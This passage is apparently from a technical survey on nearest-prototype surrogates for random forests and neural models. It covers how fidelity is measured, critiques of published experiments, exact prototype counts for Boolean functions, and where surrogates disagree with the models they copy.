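Even on tasks that suit ProtoSurE, a person can follow its calculation only from the sentence vectors onwards, because the text encoder that produces them is itself a neural network. This encoder does not come from the language model that ProtoSurE copies, whereas KMEx uses the encoder of the model it copies. ProtoSurE may therefore treat two sentences as similar when the language model represents them quite differently.

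## How closely surrogates match tree ensembles

In experiments published in 2026 that used six data sets, nearest-prototype surrogates agreed with their random forests on 61% to 100% of test cases. Most matched the forest more closely than a logistic regression or a single decision tree trained to imitate it. Earlier experiments compared only how well the surrogate and the forest predicted the true labels, and those scores are consistent with a wide range of agreement rates between the two.

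### Measuring agreement

Researchers estimate fidelity on held-out inputs because the prototypes are chosen to lie close to the training inputs, so an estimate made on the training inputs would be too high.

Unlike accuracy, fidelity needs no true labels. A hospital can test a surrogate on every record it holds, including those of patients whose outcome it does not yet know. If the measured fidelity on n inputs is F, the 95% margin of error is about

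$$1.96\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}.$$

At a fidelity of 90%, the margin is 4.7 percentage points for 154 inputs and 0.6 points for 10,000.

A high score may still mean little if f returns the same label most of the time. Suppose f labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs "no" and 100 "yes", and g's labels compare with f's as follows.

| | f returns "no" | f returns "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| g returns "no" | 880 | 60 |
| g returns "yes" | 20 | 40 |

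The models agree on 920 inputs, so fidelity is 92%. A surrogate that returned "no" for every input would reach 90%, so the prototypes add only two percentage points.

Calculating fidelity separately for each class exposes the problem. Here g agrees with f on 97.8% of the inputs that f labels "no", but on only 40% of those it labels "yes". The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) cites Moradi and Samwald (2021) for this approach to unbalanced data. The classes can come from the true labels or from f's predictions. For a surrogate, f's predictions are better, because g has to reproduce a "yes" from f even when the true answer is "no".

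The inputs can also be grouped by g's label. Of the 60 inputs that g labels "yes", f also labels 40 "yes", or 67%. This figure matters most to someone who sees only g's answer. The same calculation for a single prototype gives the share of inputs in its cell (those nearest to it) that f labels the same way. A list with 95% fidelity overall may include a prototype whose label disagrees with f's on half of the inputs in its cell.

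Cohen's kappa combines these considerations in one number:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - E}{1 - E},$$

where E is the agreement to expect if g returned each label as often as it does now, but at random. In the example, E is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.852, so κ is 0.46. A surrogate that always returns "no" has a κ of 0, and one that matches f everywhere has a κ of 1.

### What accuracy reveals about fidelity

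Let a be the accuracy of f, b the accuracy of g, and c the share of inputs on which both are right. Both are wrong on the remaining 1 − a − b + c. If there are only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so

$$\text{fidelity} = c + (1 - a - b + c) = 1 - a - b + 2c.$$

The two accuracies do not determine c. It can be as large as the smaller of a and b, or as small as a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models before and after compression, proves these limits and uses the term "accuracy blindness" for the problem. Substituting them into the formula gives the limits from the KMEx comparison, except that the lower one is tighter when a + b is below 1:

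$$|a + b - 1| \;\leq\; \text{fidelity} \;\leq\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) derives the same range while comparing image classifiers with people. With more than two classes, two wrong answers may differ, so only the earlier limits apply.

Two accurate models also often agree by chance, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. If f and g are each right on 90% of inputs and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. The surrogate g would then have 82% fidelity while repeating only a tenth of f's errors.

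With two classes, the share of inputs on which both models are wrong is

$$\frac{F - (a + b - 1)}{2}.$$

With the same two accuracies and a fidelity of 95%, the figure is 7.5%, so g repeats three quarters of f's errors. Anyone using a surrogate to study f's mistakes should calculate this share as well as the overall fidelity.

### The scores from 2020 and 2024

In the 2020 version of their paper, Tan and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each true class. The limits above still apply if each true class is given half the weight. On the diabetes data, the forest scored 0.72 and a surrogate 0.77, so agreement weighted this way could be anywhere from 49% to 95%.

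On T-COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, a surrogate scored 0.68 and its forest scored 0.56. The surrogate classified better, so it must disagree with the forest on at least 12% of class-balanced inputs, which makes it a less faithful match. In a population where the rarer class makes up 30%, the two would disagree on at least 7% of inputs.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also say that they used balanced accuracy to evaluate A-PETE in 2024, but the calculation they describe gives plain accuracy. They weight each class's accuracy by that class's share of the examples. If a class has 90 of 100 examples and 81 are classified correctly, it contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is its number of correct answers divided by 100. Adding up the classes therefore gives the share of all examples classified correctly.

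| Data set | Forest | A-PETE | Prototypes | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.92 | 7 | 85–99% |
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 5 | 46–100% |
| Compass (defendants) | 0.66 | 0.32 | 23 | 2–66% |
| RHC (hospital patients) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 9 | 48–98% |
| MNIST (digits 4 and 9) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 19 | 96–98% |
| Caltech-256 (guitars and mandolins) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 6 | 39–99% |

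The last column assumes that each surrogate copied the forest in the same row. This is uncertain, because Karolczak and Stefanowski tuned the number of features considered at each split separately for each selection method. On the diabetes data, for example, SM-A and SM-WA used forests with different settings.

They conclude that the prototypes may capture what is needed to imitate the forest, except on Compass. Only the digit result comes close to showing this, and even there, two unrelated models with accuracies of 99% and 97% would agree on about 96% of the images.

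On Compass, A-PETE had an accuracy of 0.32, and SM-A and SM-WA had 0.30 each, all well below the 0.50 expected from random guessing between two classes. Swapping the labels of A-PETE's 23 prototypes would raise its accuracy to 0.68, slightly above the forest's. Having too few prototypes can make a surrogate uninformative, but it does not normally make it this much worse than chance.

Mixed-up labels in the program could produce such a score, as could a tie-break that gives most inputs the label of a rare class, if many inputs share no leaf with any prototype. The numerical coding of categories is a less likely cause, because the forest reached 0.66 with the same coding. A similar problem may have affected SM-WA on the hospital data, where it scored 0.40 while SM-A, with two more prototypes, scored 0.74.

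Using more prototypes did not reliably give better scores. SM-A could use up to 20 on the diabetes data, but its best result came with three. It never removes a prototype, so its longer lists all began with those three, and adding up to 17 more did not improve the score. On the guitars and mandolins, SM-WA scored 0.72 with five prototypes and SM-A scored 0.70 with 16.

### Direct measurements on six data sets

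In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski compared each surrogate's labels with the forest's predictions on six data sets, which have between 7 and 31 features. They tested SM-A, A-PETE and G-KM, which picks the same number of prototypes for every class.

They also trained three other surrogates on the forest's predictions: naive Bayes, logistic regression, and a decision tree with at most 15 questions on any path. Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence for a class and multiplies the probabilities. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the features. The table gives fidelity in percent for these surrogates and for the prototype methods without the feature-importance term.

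| Data set | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Decision tree | A-PETE | G-KM | SM-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Quality | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 93.2 | 78.7 |
| Australia Rain | 85.9 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 93.0 | 95.6 | 89.3 |
| Breast Cancer | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Diabetes | 89.0 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |
| Passenger Satisfaction | 91.3 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
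| Wine Quality | 70.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Average | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 87.9 |

G-KM beat all three rivals on every data set. A-PETE beat all three on four data sets, and SM-A did so on three. On Apple Quality, A-PETE and SM-A both lost to every rival, and on Australia Rain both lost to logistic regression.

Karolczak and Stefanowski report that the prototype surrogates' advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.05) under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each difference. G-KM beat the best rival on each of the six data sets, which gives a two-sided p of 0.03, the lowest possible with six pairs.

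In the well-known version of the diabetes data, 500 of the 768 patients do not have diabetes, so a surrogate that always answers "no" would probably match a good forest on about two thirds of cases. All six surrogates did much better than that. The margin may be smaller on Australia Rain, because a surrogate that never predicts rain would already agree with the forest on most days in a dry climate.

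The feature-importance term described earlier made little difference to fidelity on average. Karolczak and Stefanowski tried it with two importance measures, Tree SHAP and Tree Interpreter, for three selection methods on six data sets. Adding the term raised fidelity in 15 of the 36 comparisons, lowered it in 15 and did not change it in six. Average fidelity was 89.8% without the term, 88.5% with Tree SHAP and 89.4% with Tree Interpreter.

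They nevertheless describe a positive trend, with p ≈ 0.068. A one-sided test gives about the same value if it uses the better of the two importance measures for each method and data set. This selection favours the new term.

Individual changes were large in both directions. With Tree SHAP, G-KM rose from 79.8% to 86.7% on Wine Quality, while SM-A fell from 78.7% to 61.1% on Apple Quality. Setting β to zero removes the term, so a thorough search over β that included zero could never do worse than the plain method. Since some scores fell, the search must have either excluded zero or missed better settings. The plain methods' scores may also depend on how well the search went.

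### Does the comparison favour prototypes?

The prototype surrogates measured distance with the forest's own trees, while naive Bayes, logistic regression and the decision tree received only the original features. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) shows that decision trees and many ensembles are themselves nearest-neighbour methods with a distance learned from the data. A surrogate that uses the forest's distance therefore already contains much of what the forest learned, information that the other three models lacked.

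Logistic regression would also benefit from knowing which leaves an example reaches. With those leaves as inputs, it could in principle exactly reproduce a two-class forest that averages its trees, because the forest's score is a sum with one term per leaf. But it would have thousands of weights and be no easier to read than the forest. A fairer test of the prototypes themselves would either use a distance based on the original features or give the other surrogates a manageable summary of the leaves.

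The tuning probably raised the scores as well. Karolczak and Stefanowski chose the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test set, according to the captions in *Alike Parts*. If 20 settings all had a true fidelity of 88% and their results on 154 test cases were independent, the best would score about 93% on average by chance. Similar settings tend to produce similar surrogates, so the real effect is likely to be smaller. Naive Bayes has hardly anything to tune, so it gains less from this procedure.

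Some of the test sets were also small. The published diabetes scores correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 154, a fifth of the dataset's 768. G-KM agreed with the forest on 140 of these cases, while naive Bayes and logistic regression each agreed with it on 137. Each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

A sign test is more precise because all the surrogates were tested on the same cases. It counts only the cases where exactly one of the two surrogates being compared agrees with f. In the outcome most favorable to G-KM on the diabetes data, there are three such cases and G-KM agrees with f on all of them, which gives p = 0.25. The difference on this data set is therefore not significant, regardless of which cases each surrogate agrees with f on.

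The other data sets with recognizable counts give a mixed picture:

- **Passenger Satisfaction** appears to have 104 test cases. A-PETE agreed with the forest on 100 and naive Bayes on 95, so p is at least 0.06.
- **Breast Cancer** appears to have 114. All three prototype methods agreed with the forest on every case and naive Bayes on 108, so p is 0.03. Even a perfect score on 114 cases is compatible with a true disagreement of up to about 2.6%.
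- **Wine Quality** appears to have 420. G-KM agreed with the forest on 335 and its best rivals on 296. This difference remains significant (p < 0.01) under any possible overlap.

These calculations do not correct for tuning on the test set. Both problems are easy to fix, since f can label as many new inputs as the researchers can find. They could choose the settings on one large set of unlabelled inputs and measure fidelity on another.

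The number of prototypes also matters, but the results table doesn't include it. G-KM and SM-A minimize the same kind of distance, yet G-KM scored 14.5 points higher on Apple Quality, possibly because it used more prototypes. A decision tree with 15 levels of questions can have up to 32,768 leaves, so it isn't necessarily readable either. Without comparing surrogates of similar size, we can't tell which type gives the best fidelity for the effort of reading it.

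The scores can depend heavily on the set-up. In *This part looks alike this*, Karolczak and Stefanowski tested the same three methods on the same six data sets in 2025 and reported accuracy. Without the feature-importance term, SM-A scored 34.4% on Breast Cancer and A-PETE 48.8%, while G-KM scored 93.9%. If the forest was right on about 93% of cases, as in the 2024 experiment, SM-A's fidelity was at most 41%, compared with 100% in the run a year later.

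In the 2025 paper, the feature-importance term also improved accuracy in all 18 comparisons. On Australia Rain, for example, A-PETE's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 76.7%. In 2026, the plain version of A-PETE had a fidelity of 93.0% on these data, higher than either version with the term. The large gains in 2025 may therefore have come mainly from poor settings for the plain methods.

### Tree distance against Euclidean distance

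Yampolsky and colleagues changed the distance but kept the selection method the same, which helps separate the effect of the forest's distance from that of the prototypes. They measured weighted F1 on test data. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size. Like accuracy, it compares predictions with the true labels.

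The table shows their results for prototypes chosen by a version of k-medoids.

| Data set | Forest | Euclidean | Original proximity | GAP proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.760 | 0.639 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.978 | 0.912 | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| German credit | 0.668 | 0.549 | 0.643 | 0.677 |
| MNIST (digits 4 and 9) | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Investment funds | not reported | 0.330 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
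| Average | | 0.683 | 0.778 | 0.780 |

Using a distance derived from the forest instead of Euclidean distance raised F1 by almost ten points on average. The improvement was largest for the investment funds data, which mixes numerical and categorical features. It was almost zero for the digits data, where every feature is a pixel's brightness, measured on the same scale. This pattern is consistent with Euclidean distance failing mainly because it weights unlike features badly.

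The choice between the two forest proximities matters much less. Yampolsky and colleagues conclude that GAP gave the best results overall, but its lead over the original proximity was only 0.002 and depended on the German credit data. The original proximity scored higher on three of the five data sets. With a second selection method, which looks for examples in dense regions, GAP led by 0.010 on average. The GAP theorem concerns the vote of all the training examples, so we had little reason to expect a large advantage when the surrogate uses only the nearest prototype.

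F1 cannot be used in the limits on fidelity derived above, but a difference in F1 on the same test data does prove that two models disagree on some labels, because identical labels would give identical scores. With GAP proximity, the surrogate had an F1 of 0.677 on the German credit data and the forest had 0.668, so the surrogate predicted the true labels slightly better and did not match the forest exactly.

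Yampolsky and colleagues value such results because a nearest-prototype classifier takes less computation than a forest. This advantage disappears when the distance comes from the forest. Finding the nearest prototype then requires sending the new input through every tree, and the leaves it reaches already determine f's label. The surrogate can still help explain that label.

### Trees as surrogates for a forest

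Researchers can also summarize a forest with a few representative trees instead of representative examples. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such summaries match forests of 500 trees. Because these forests predict numbers, the researchers measured fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the forest's.

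One surrogate that Kronziel and colleagues used is the most representative tree, the tree with the smallest average distance to all the others. It is the medoid of the forest, just as a prototype can be the medoid of a group of examples. The researchers used between one and ten such trees, either taking the highest-ranked ones or clustering the forest and taking one from each cluster. They also built artificial trees by combining splits from the forest and included randomly chosen trees as a control.

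Adding trees generally brought the predictions closer to the forest's. On most of the 19 benchmark data sets, the representative trees from clusters matched the forest best, closely followed by the highest-ranked trees. The artificial trees had fewer leaves but generally matched the forest less well in larger ensembles. They took a median of 12 minutes to construct, compared with less than a second for the representative trees.

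The random trees were often worse in small ensembles, but they approached the performance of the carefully chosen ones as the ensembles grew. Much of the improvement therefore came from averaging several trees rather than from how they were chosen. A similar control would be useful for prototypes, using randomly chosen examples with the forest's distance. If its fidelity were nearly the same as G-KM's, most of G-KM's fidelity would be due to the distance.

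Vidal and Ferry describe the "born-again trees" algorithm of Vidal and Schiffer (2020), which converts a random forest or a boosted ensemble into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same label for every possible input. The tree therefore has 100% fidelity on any distribution, whereas the perfect scores on Breast Cancer apply only to the cases tested. Finding this tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, and the tree may still be too large to read.

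Prototypes could give the same guarantee with tree distance. The thresholds in a forest divide the input space into boxes, and all inputs in the same box reach the same leaves. One prototype in every box would put each input at distance 0 from a prototype with the right label. But eight features with nine thresholds each produce 100 million boxes, and most would contain no real example to use as a prototype.

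## Why and where the surrogate disagrees with the model

A nearest-prototype surrogate can disagree with f only on inputs that are at least as close to f's decision boundary as to the nearest prototype. These disagreements therefore occur near the boundary or far from every prototype. Removing all of them can take a very large number of prototypes, especially if every prototype must be a real example.

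### When agreement is certain

Write δ(x) for the distance from x to the closest input that f labels differently, and p* for the prototype nearest to x. Then

$$d(x, p^*) < \delta(x) \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) = f(x).$$

Every input that f labels differently from x is at least δ(x) away from x. Since p* is closer to x than δ(x), f gives it the same label as x, and g returns that label.

In the 0-to-10 example, f returns "yes" from 3 to 7. With prototypes at 2, 5 and 9, the condition gives the following results.

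| Prototype | Its cell | Inputs that meet the condition | Inputs where g and f disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 3.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 to 7 | 4 to 6 | none |
| 9 | 7 to 10 | 8 to 10 | none |

The condition guarantees agreement on 65% of inputs, and g agrees with the model on another 30% without a guarantee, for a fidelity of 95%. For example, the input 6.5 is 0.5 from the boundary and 1.5 from its prototype, so the condition doesn't cover it, but the prototype has the same label the model gives the input.

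Errors can also occur far from the boundary. If the only prototypes are at 2 and 5, g returns "yes" for the input 10, while f returns "no". That input is 3 from the boundary but 5 from its nearest prototype.

Someone who uses g usually doesn't know δ(x). Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, search for the nearest part of the boundary by sampling inputs in a sphere around x and enlarging the sphere until f's label changes. If the search finds a different label at distance D, then δ(x) is at most D. A prototype farther away than D therefore fails the condition, and a nearer one may fail too, because random sampling can miss inputs closer than D that have a different label. Random forests avoid this difficulty because the bound derived earlier from the trees' votes uses only quantities that a program can read from the forest.

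### What an exact copy costs

With Euclidean distance, as shown earlier, an exact copy of f needs at least one prototype in every separate piece of a class's region, but it may need more. Suppose f returns "high risk" for patients who are over 60 and have a blood pressure over 140. Each class's region is in one piece, but the boundary between them has a corner, and two prototypes can produce only a straight boundary. Three prototypes are enough: a "high risk" patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150, and "low risk" patients at (50, 150) and (70, 130). Each "low risk" prototype is the mirror image of the "high risk" one across one side of the corner. The same construction works for any convex region with flat sides, using one point inside and one mirror image per side. A box in ten features has 20 sides, so this construction uses 21 prototypes. No finite number of prototypes can copy a curved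 boundary exactly.

A straight boundary needs only two prototypes, provided they mirror each other across it. Real training examples rarely do. Suppose f approves every applicant who earns more than $50,000, whatever their age. A builder who measures income in thousands of dollars picks a rejected 40-year-old who earns 45 and an approved 50-year-old who earns 55. Both are equally far from f's boundary, but they also differ in age, so g approves an applicant when

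$$\text{income} + \text{age} > 95.$$

The surrogate agrees with f for 45-year-olds, but its income threshold is $65,000 for a 30-year-old and only $35,000 for a 60-year-old. Two prototypes of the same age would have reproduced f exactly.

A builder who knows nothing about the shape of f's boundary could try to place a prototype near every possible input. If every input is within 0.1 of a prototype, g can disagree with f only within 0.1 of the boundary. With each of d features scaled from 0 to 1, this takes at least 5ᵈ prototypes, because a ball of radius 0.1 fits inside a cube of side 0.2 and it takes 5ᵈ such cubes to fill the space. The minimum is therefore five prototypes for one feature, 25 for two and nearly ten million for ten.

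Real data usually occupy a small part of that space, and g needs few prototypes far from the boundary. A particular f may therefore need far fewer than the ten million required for a guarantee that holds for every possible f.

### Exact counts for yes-or-no features

Exact prototype counts are available for a simpler setting, in which an input is a list of n answers, each 0 or 1. A Boolean function f assigns one of two labels to each of the 2ⁿ possible lists. Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020), in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions*, ask how few prototypes can reproduce f on every list. They consider both prototypes that must be valid inputs and free prototypes, whose coordinates can be any numbers.

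The two counts differ most strikingly for parity, the function that returns "yes" if the number of 1s is odd. Changing any single answer changes the label. Suppose a valid input p is a prototype, and a valid input a differs from it in one answer. Then p is at distance 1 from a and has the wrong label. Only a prototype closer than 1 could correct this, and the only valid input that close to a is a itself, so the input a must also be a prototype. Repeating the argument for its neighbours, and then for theirs, shows that the list must contain all 2ⁿ inputs.

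Free prototypes reduce the number to n + 1. Hajnal and colleagues place them at (t, t, …, t) for t = 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The squared distance from an input with w ones to such a point is

$$w(1-t)^2 + (n-w)t^2 = n\left(t - \frac{w}{n}\right)^2 + w - \frac{w^2}{n},$$

which is smallest at t = w/n. Each prototype therefore attracts exactly the inputs with one particular number of 1s. The table checks this for n = 3, where four free prototypes replace eight valid ones.

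| Ones in the input | Label | Squared distance to t = 0 | t = 1/3 | t = 2/3 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | **0** | 1/3 | 4/3 | 3 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | **2/3** | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 1 | **2/3** | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | **0** |

For 20 answers, the counts are 21 free prototypes and 1,048,576 valid ones.

Hajnal and colleagues also prove that parity needs all n + 1 prototypes. They turn any set of m prototypes into a polynomial with m terms whose sign gives the label, and an earlier theorem shows that such a polynomial for parity has at least n + 1 terms. For n = 2, parity is the XOR of two answers, which *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neurons* (2024) uses as an example alongside AND. Two prototypes suffice for AND because a straight line separates its two labels, but no straight line separates the labels of XOR, so XOR needs three.

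The same diagonal construction works for any function that depends only on the number of 1s. *On the Information Capacity of Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2023) adds that some of these functions need fewer prototypes, because the label can stay the same over a range of counts.

The rule about separate pieces assumes that g must match f everywhere in the space. For parity, only the 0-or-1 lists count, so a cell can include the points between them without causing a disagreement that counts. One free prototype can therefore cover many "yes" inputs, even though they are all isolated from one another. If the prototypes must be valid inputs, the rule applies again. *Nearest Neighbor Complexity and Boolean Circuits* (DiCicco, Podolskii and Reichman, 2024) proves that every connected piece of the "yes" inputs then needs its own prototype, where two inputs are connected if they differ in one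 answer.

Free prototypes have the same problem as the synthetic ones described earlier, since no patient has the answers (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The higher count therefore applies to anyone who wants to show real cases.

The number of valid prototypes needed can be large even for very simple functions. Suppose f returns "yes" if at least t of 20 warning signs are present. The boundary is straight, so two free prototypes always suffice. *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions* (Anthony, 2026) gives an exact formula for the number of valid prototypes, and the following figures come from that formula.

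| Signs required for "yes" | Free prototypes | Valid prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 2 | 21 |
| At least 2 of 20 | 2 | 68 |
| At least 4 of 20 | 2 | at least 140 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 2 | 12 |

In the third row, the "yes" prototype nearest to a patient with exactly four signs must have all four of them and at most seven signs in total. Such a prototype contains at most 35 of the 4,845 possible groups of four among 20 signs, so the surrogate needs at least 139 "yes" prototypes, plus one "no". If f instead required 20 signs out of 100, the same calculation would give more than 7.7 billion "yes" prototypes.

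A surrogate can need far fewer prototypes to agree with f on most inputs than to copy it exactly. Here f outputs "yes" when at least four of the 20 answers are 1. Only 0.13% of all possible lists of answers have fewer than four 1s, so a surrogate with a single "yes" prototype agrees with f on the other 99.87%. But if most real patients have few warning signs, almost all of them may fall in the 0.13% where the surrogate disagrees with f.

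Most Boolean functions need far more prototypes than these. Anthony proves that, for large n, almost all of them need more than 2ⁿ⁻¹/n² free prototypes, or at least about half of all the inputs if the prototypes must be valid. However, "almost all" refers to functions with randomly assigned labels, and a trained classifier has more structure. DiCicco and colleagues show that m + 1 free prototypes are enough if f returns "yes" whenever any of m combinations of answers occurs. A decision tree with m "yes" leaves is one such function. The prototypes in the proof have coordinates such as 3/2 and −1/2, so they don't correspond to possible inputs. If the prototypes must be valid, some rule sets of moderate length need exponentially many.

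### Rare groups and exceptions

A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still disagree with the model on an entire group of people. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have had a transplant, and f's output depends on one blood test differently for them than for other patients. If no prototype is a transplant patient, g matches them with patients who have similar readings but no transplant. It could then disagree with f on every transplant patient and on 2% of other patients, and overall fidelity would still be about 97%.

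Having a prototype for each class does not ensure that transplant patients have one, because they may fall in both classes. The k-medoids objective can leave them out for the same reason it can leave out a rare class.

Measuring fidelity separately for the group would reveal the problem, but an ordinary test set may contain too few of its members for a precise estimate. With ten transplant patients and a fidelity of 90%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. The hospital can reduce this margin by running f on every transplant record it has, but it must first know which groups to check.

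Exceptions within a region cause a different kind of error. Suppose inputs again range from 0 to 10, but f returns "yes" only from 4.9 to 5.1. With prototypes at 2 and 8, g always returns "no" and has a fidelity of 98%. Adding a correctly labelled prototype at 5 makes g return "yes" from 3.5 to 6.5, and fidelity falls to 72%. The new prototype's cell stays narrow only if there is also a "no" prototype on each side, at 4.8 and 5.2.

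With more features, an exception needs more such neighbours. The argument for parity applies to any Boolean function. If an exact surrogate uses only valid inputs as prototypes, every neighbour of a prototype with the opposite label must also be a prototype. If f returns "yes" for just one combination of 20 answers, such a surrogate needs that combination and all 20 of its neighbours. A greedy search for fidelity would leave the exception out, because adding it alone lowers fidelity.

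### Jumps between cells and lost confidence scores

Both f and g change their labels abruptly, but they may do so in different places. With prototypes at 2, 5 and 9, g returns "no" for 3.49 and "yes" for 3.51, while f returns "yes" for both. Anyone using g to find what change would reverse f's decision would get the wrong answer. Even where the label stays the same, a tiny change can move the input into another cell and replace the displayed prototype with a very different one. Vidal and Ferry list instability among the weaknesses of after-the-fact explanations.

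Most classifiers calculate a score before they return a label. A forest returns "yes" whether 51% or 99% of its trees vote "yes", but a doctor might order another test if the vote was 51%. The plain nearest-prototype rule discards the score.

One repair is to store f's score for each prototype and return it with the label. For a forest that gives each tree one vote, the earlier argument about shared leaves also limits the error. If s(x) is the share of trees that vote "yes" for x, then

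$$|s(x) - s(p)| \leq d(x, p).$$

At a distance of 0.7, as in the ten-tree mismatch described earlier, the stored score could be wrong by up to 70 percentage points.

The distances to competing prototypes are a poor substitute for f's score because they show how far x is from g's boundary, which may be in the wrong place. For example, with a "no" prototype at 2 and a "yes" prototype at 5, the input 10 is 8 from the "no" prototype and 5 from the "yes" prototype. That looks like a clear "yes", but f returns "no".

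Stored scores also help if the threshold changes. If a hospital starts flagging patients when 30% of trees vote "high risk" instead of 50%, it can relabel the prototypes from their scores. But it chose those prototypes to represent the classes under the old threshold, so they may fit the new boundary badly.

### Inputs unlike the data used to build the surrogate

A surrogate's fidelity on inputs like those used to build it is weak evidence of its fidelity on other inputs. The surrogate with prototypes at 2 and 5, for example, disagrees with f on every input between 7 and 10. A builder whose data stopped at 7 would not see this disagreement. The surrogate would give no warning either, because the nearest-prototype rule always returns a label, however far away the nearest prototype is.

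In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well simplified versions of neural networks match the originals on new kinds of input. They trained small language models on sequences of brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

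These models use attention, which compares vectors called keys and queries to determine how much each earlier symbol affects the prediction. Friedman and colleagues used k-means to group the vectors from 1,000 training sequences, then replaced every key and query in the model's second layer with the nearest group centre. This is a nearest-prototype step inside the network, although the rest of the network still produces the prediction. In a separate test, they kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most.

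Both simplified models matched the original well on familiar arrangements of brackets with different bracket types. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original with only four directions. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified models often made different predictions. They also matched it less well on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

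A simplified model can also perform better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer use only the earlier symbol with the highest attention score, the simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting. It was slightly more accurate there, so someone who studied the simplified model would have overestimated the original.

They then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and reduced the number of directions in one attention component at a time. Agreement with the original model was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. For one component, agreement on words that had already appeared in the code was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not discernibly lower on Java code nested more deeply than the training data, so a new kind of input does not always reduce fidelity.

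The clustering test is the closest of these to a nearest-prototype surrogate, and it has the same obvious weakness because its centres come only from familiar data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that clustering data with deeper nesting might improve the match. They also warn that a feature can matter for new inputs but account for little of the variation between vectors, so the centres may miss it even with broader data. Their models were small, and they simplified only one part of each at a time. A surrogate that replaces the whole model could diverge more.

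They compare their results with a 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues, who removed connections from image classifiers to make them smaller. The smaller classifiers did worse mainly on a subset of images that people also find harder to classify. Similarly, a surrogate may disagree with the model more often on rare groups, because a short list of prototypes covers common patterns first.

### More prototypes, and better-placed ones

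Adding prototypes shortens the distance from most inputs to the nearest one, so the surrogate is guaranteed to agree with f on more inputs. The returns diminish quickly when there are many features. If the prototypes form an evenly spaced grid, the surrogate's errors lie in a strip around f's decision boundary, and the strip's width is roughly proportional to the grid spacing. Halving the spacing takes twice as many prototypes with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten.

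Concentrating the prototypes near f's boundary uses them more efficiently. Laugel and colleagues provide related evidence from a different type of surrogate, a linear model that imitates f around one input x. They compared LIME, which samples inputs from the whole feature space and gives more weight to those near x, with their own method, which samples around the point on f's boundary closest to x. Their method raised local fidelity, a score for agreement with f in a small region around each input, from 0.67 to 0.85 on credit data and from 0.86 to 0.96 on cancer data.

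The direction between two prototypes determines the angle of g's boundary, so placing them close to f's boundary isn't enough to make g match f. In the loan example, moving both applicants closer to the $50,000 line along the line that joins them would leave g's rule at "income plus age above 95". The builder should instead start from one applicant, find the closest point on f's boundary and place a second prototype at the applicant's mirror image across that point. For the 40-year-old who earns $45,000, the closest point is a 40-year-old who earns $50,000, so the second prototype is a 40-year-old who earns $55,000, and the two prototypes together reproduce f.

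A prototype's mirror image across the boundary is usually synthetic, so the builder has to run f on it to check that it has the other label. If the boundary curves, each pair of prototypes matches it only locally. Prototypes this close to the boundary are also poor examples of a typical approval or rejection, so the builder may want to keep some typical ones even if they don't improve fidelity.

### Letting several prototypes vote

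The builder can also let the k nearest prototypes vote. This reduces the influence of a single badly placed prototype, but each region then needs several prototypes. With prototypes at 2, 5 and 9, a vote of all three always returns "no", and fidelity falls from 95% to 60%.

Letting the k nearest prototypes vote can greatly reduce the number of prototypes needed for some functions. DiCicco and colleagues consider a function that takes two lists of n binary answers and returns "yes" if the number of positions where both lists have a 1 is odd. Hajnal and colleagues had shown that using only the single nearest prototype requires at least 2^(n/2) prototypes for this function, even if they can be placed anywhere. With voting, the number grows only as a power of n if k is large enough, but it still grows exponentially if k is small and fixed.

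No choice of k helps with most functions, because Anthony's bound of 2ⁿ⁻¹/n² holds for every k. Voting also makes the explanation longer, since a person has to look at all k prototypes to see why g returned its label, and some of them may have voted against that label.

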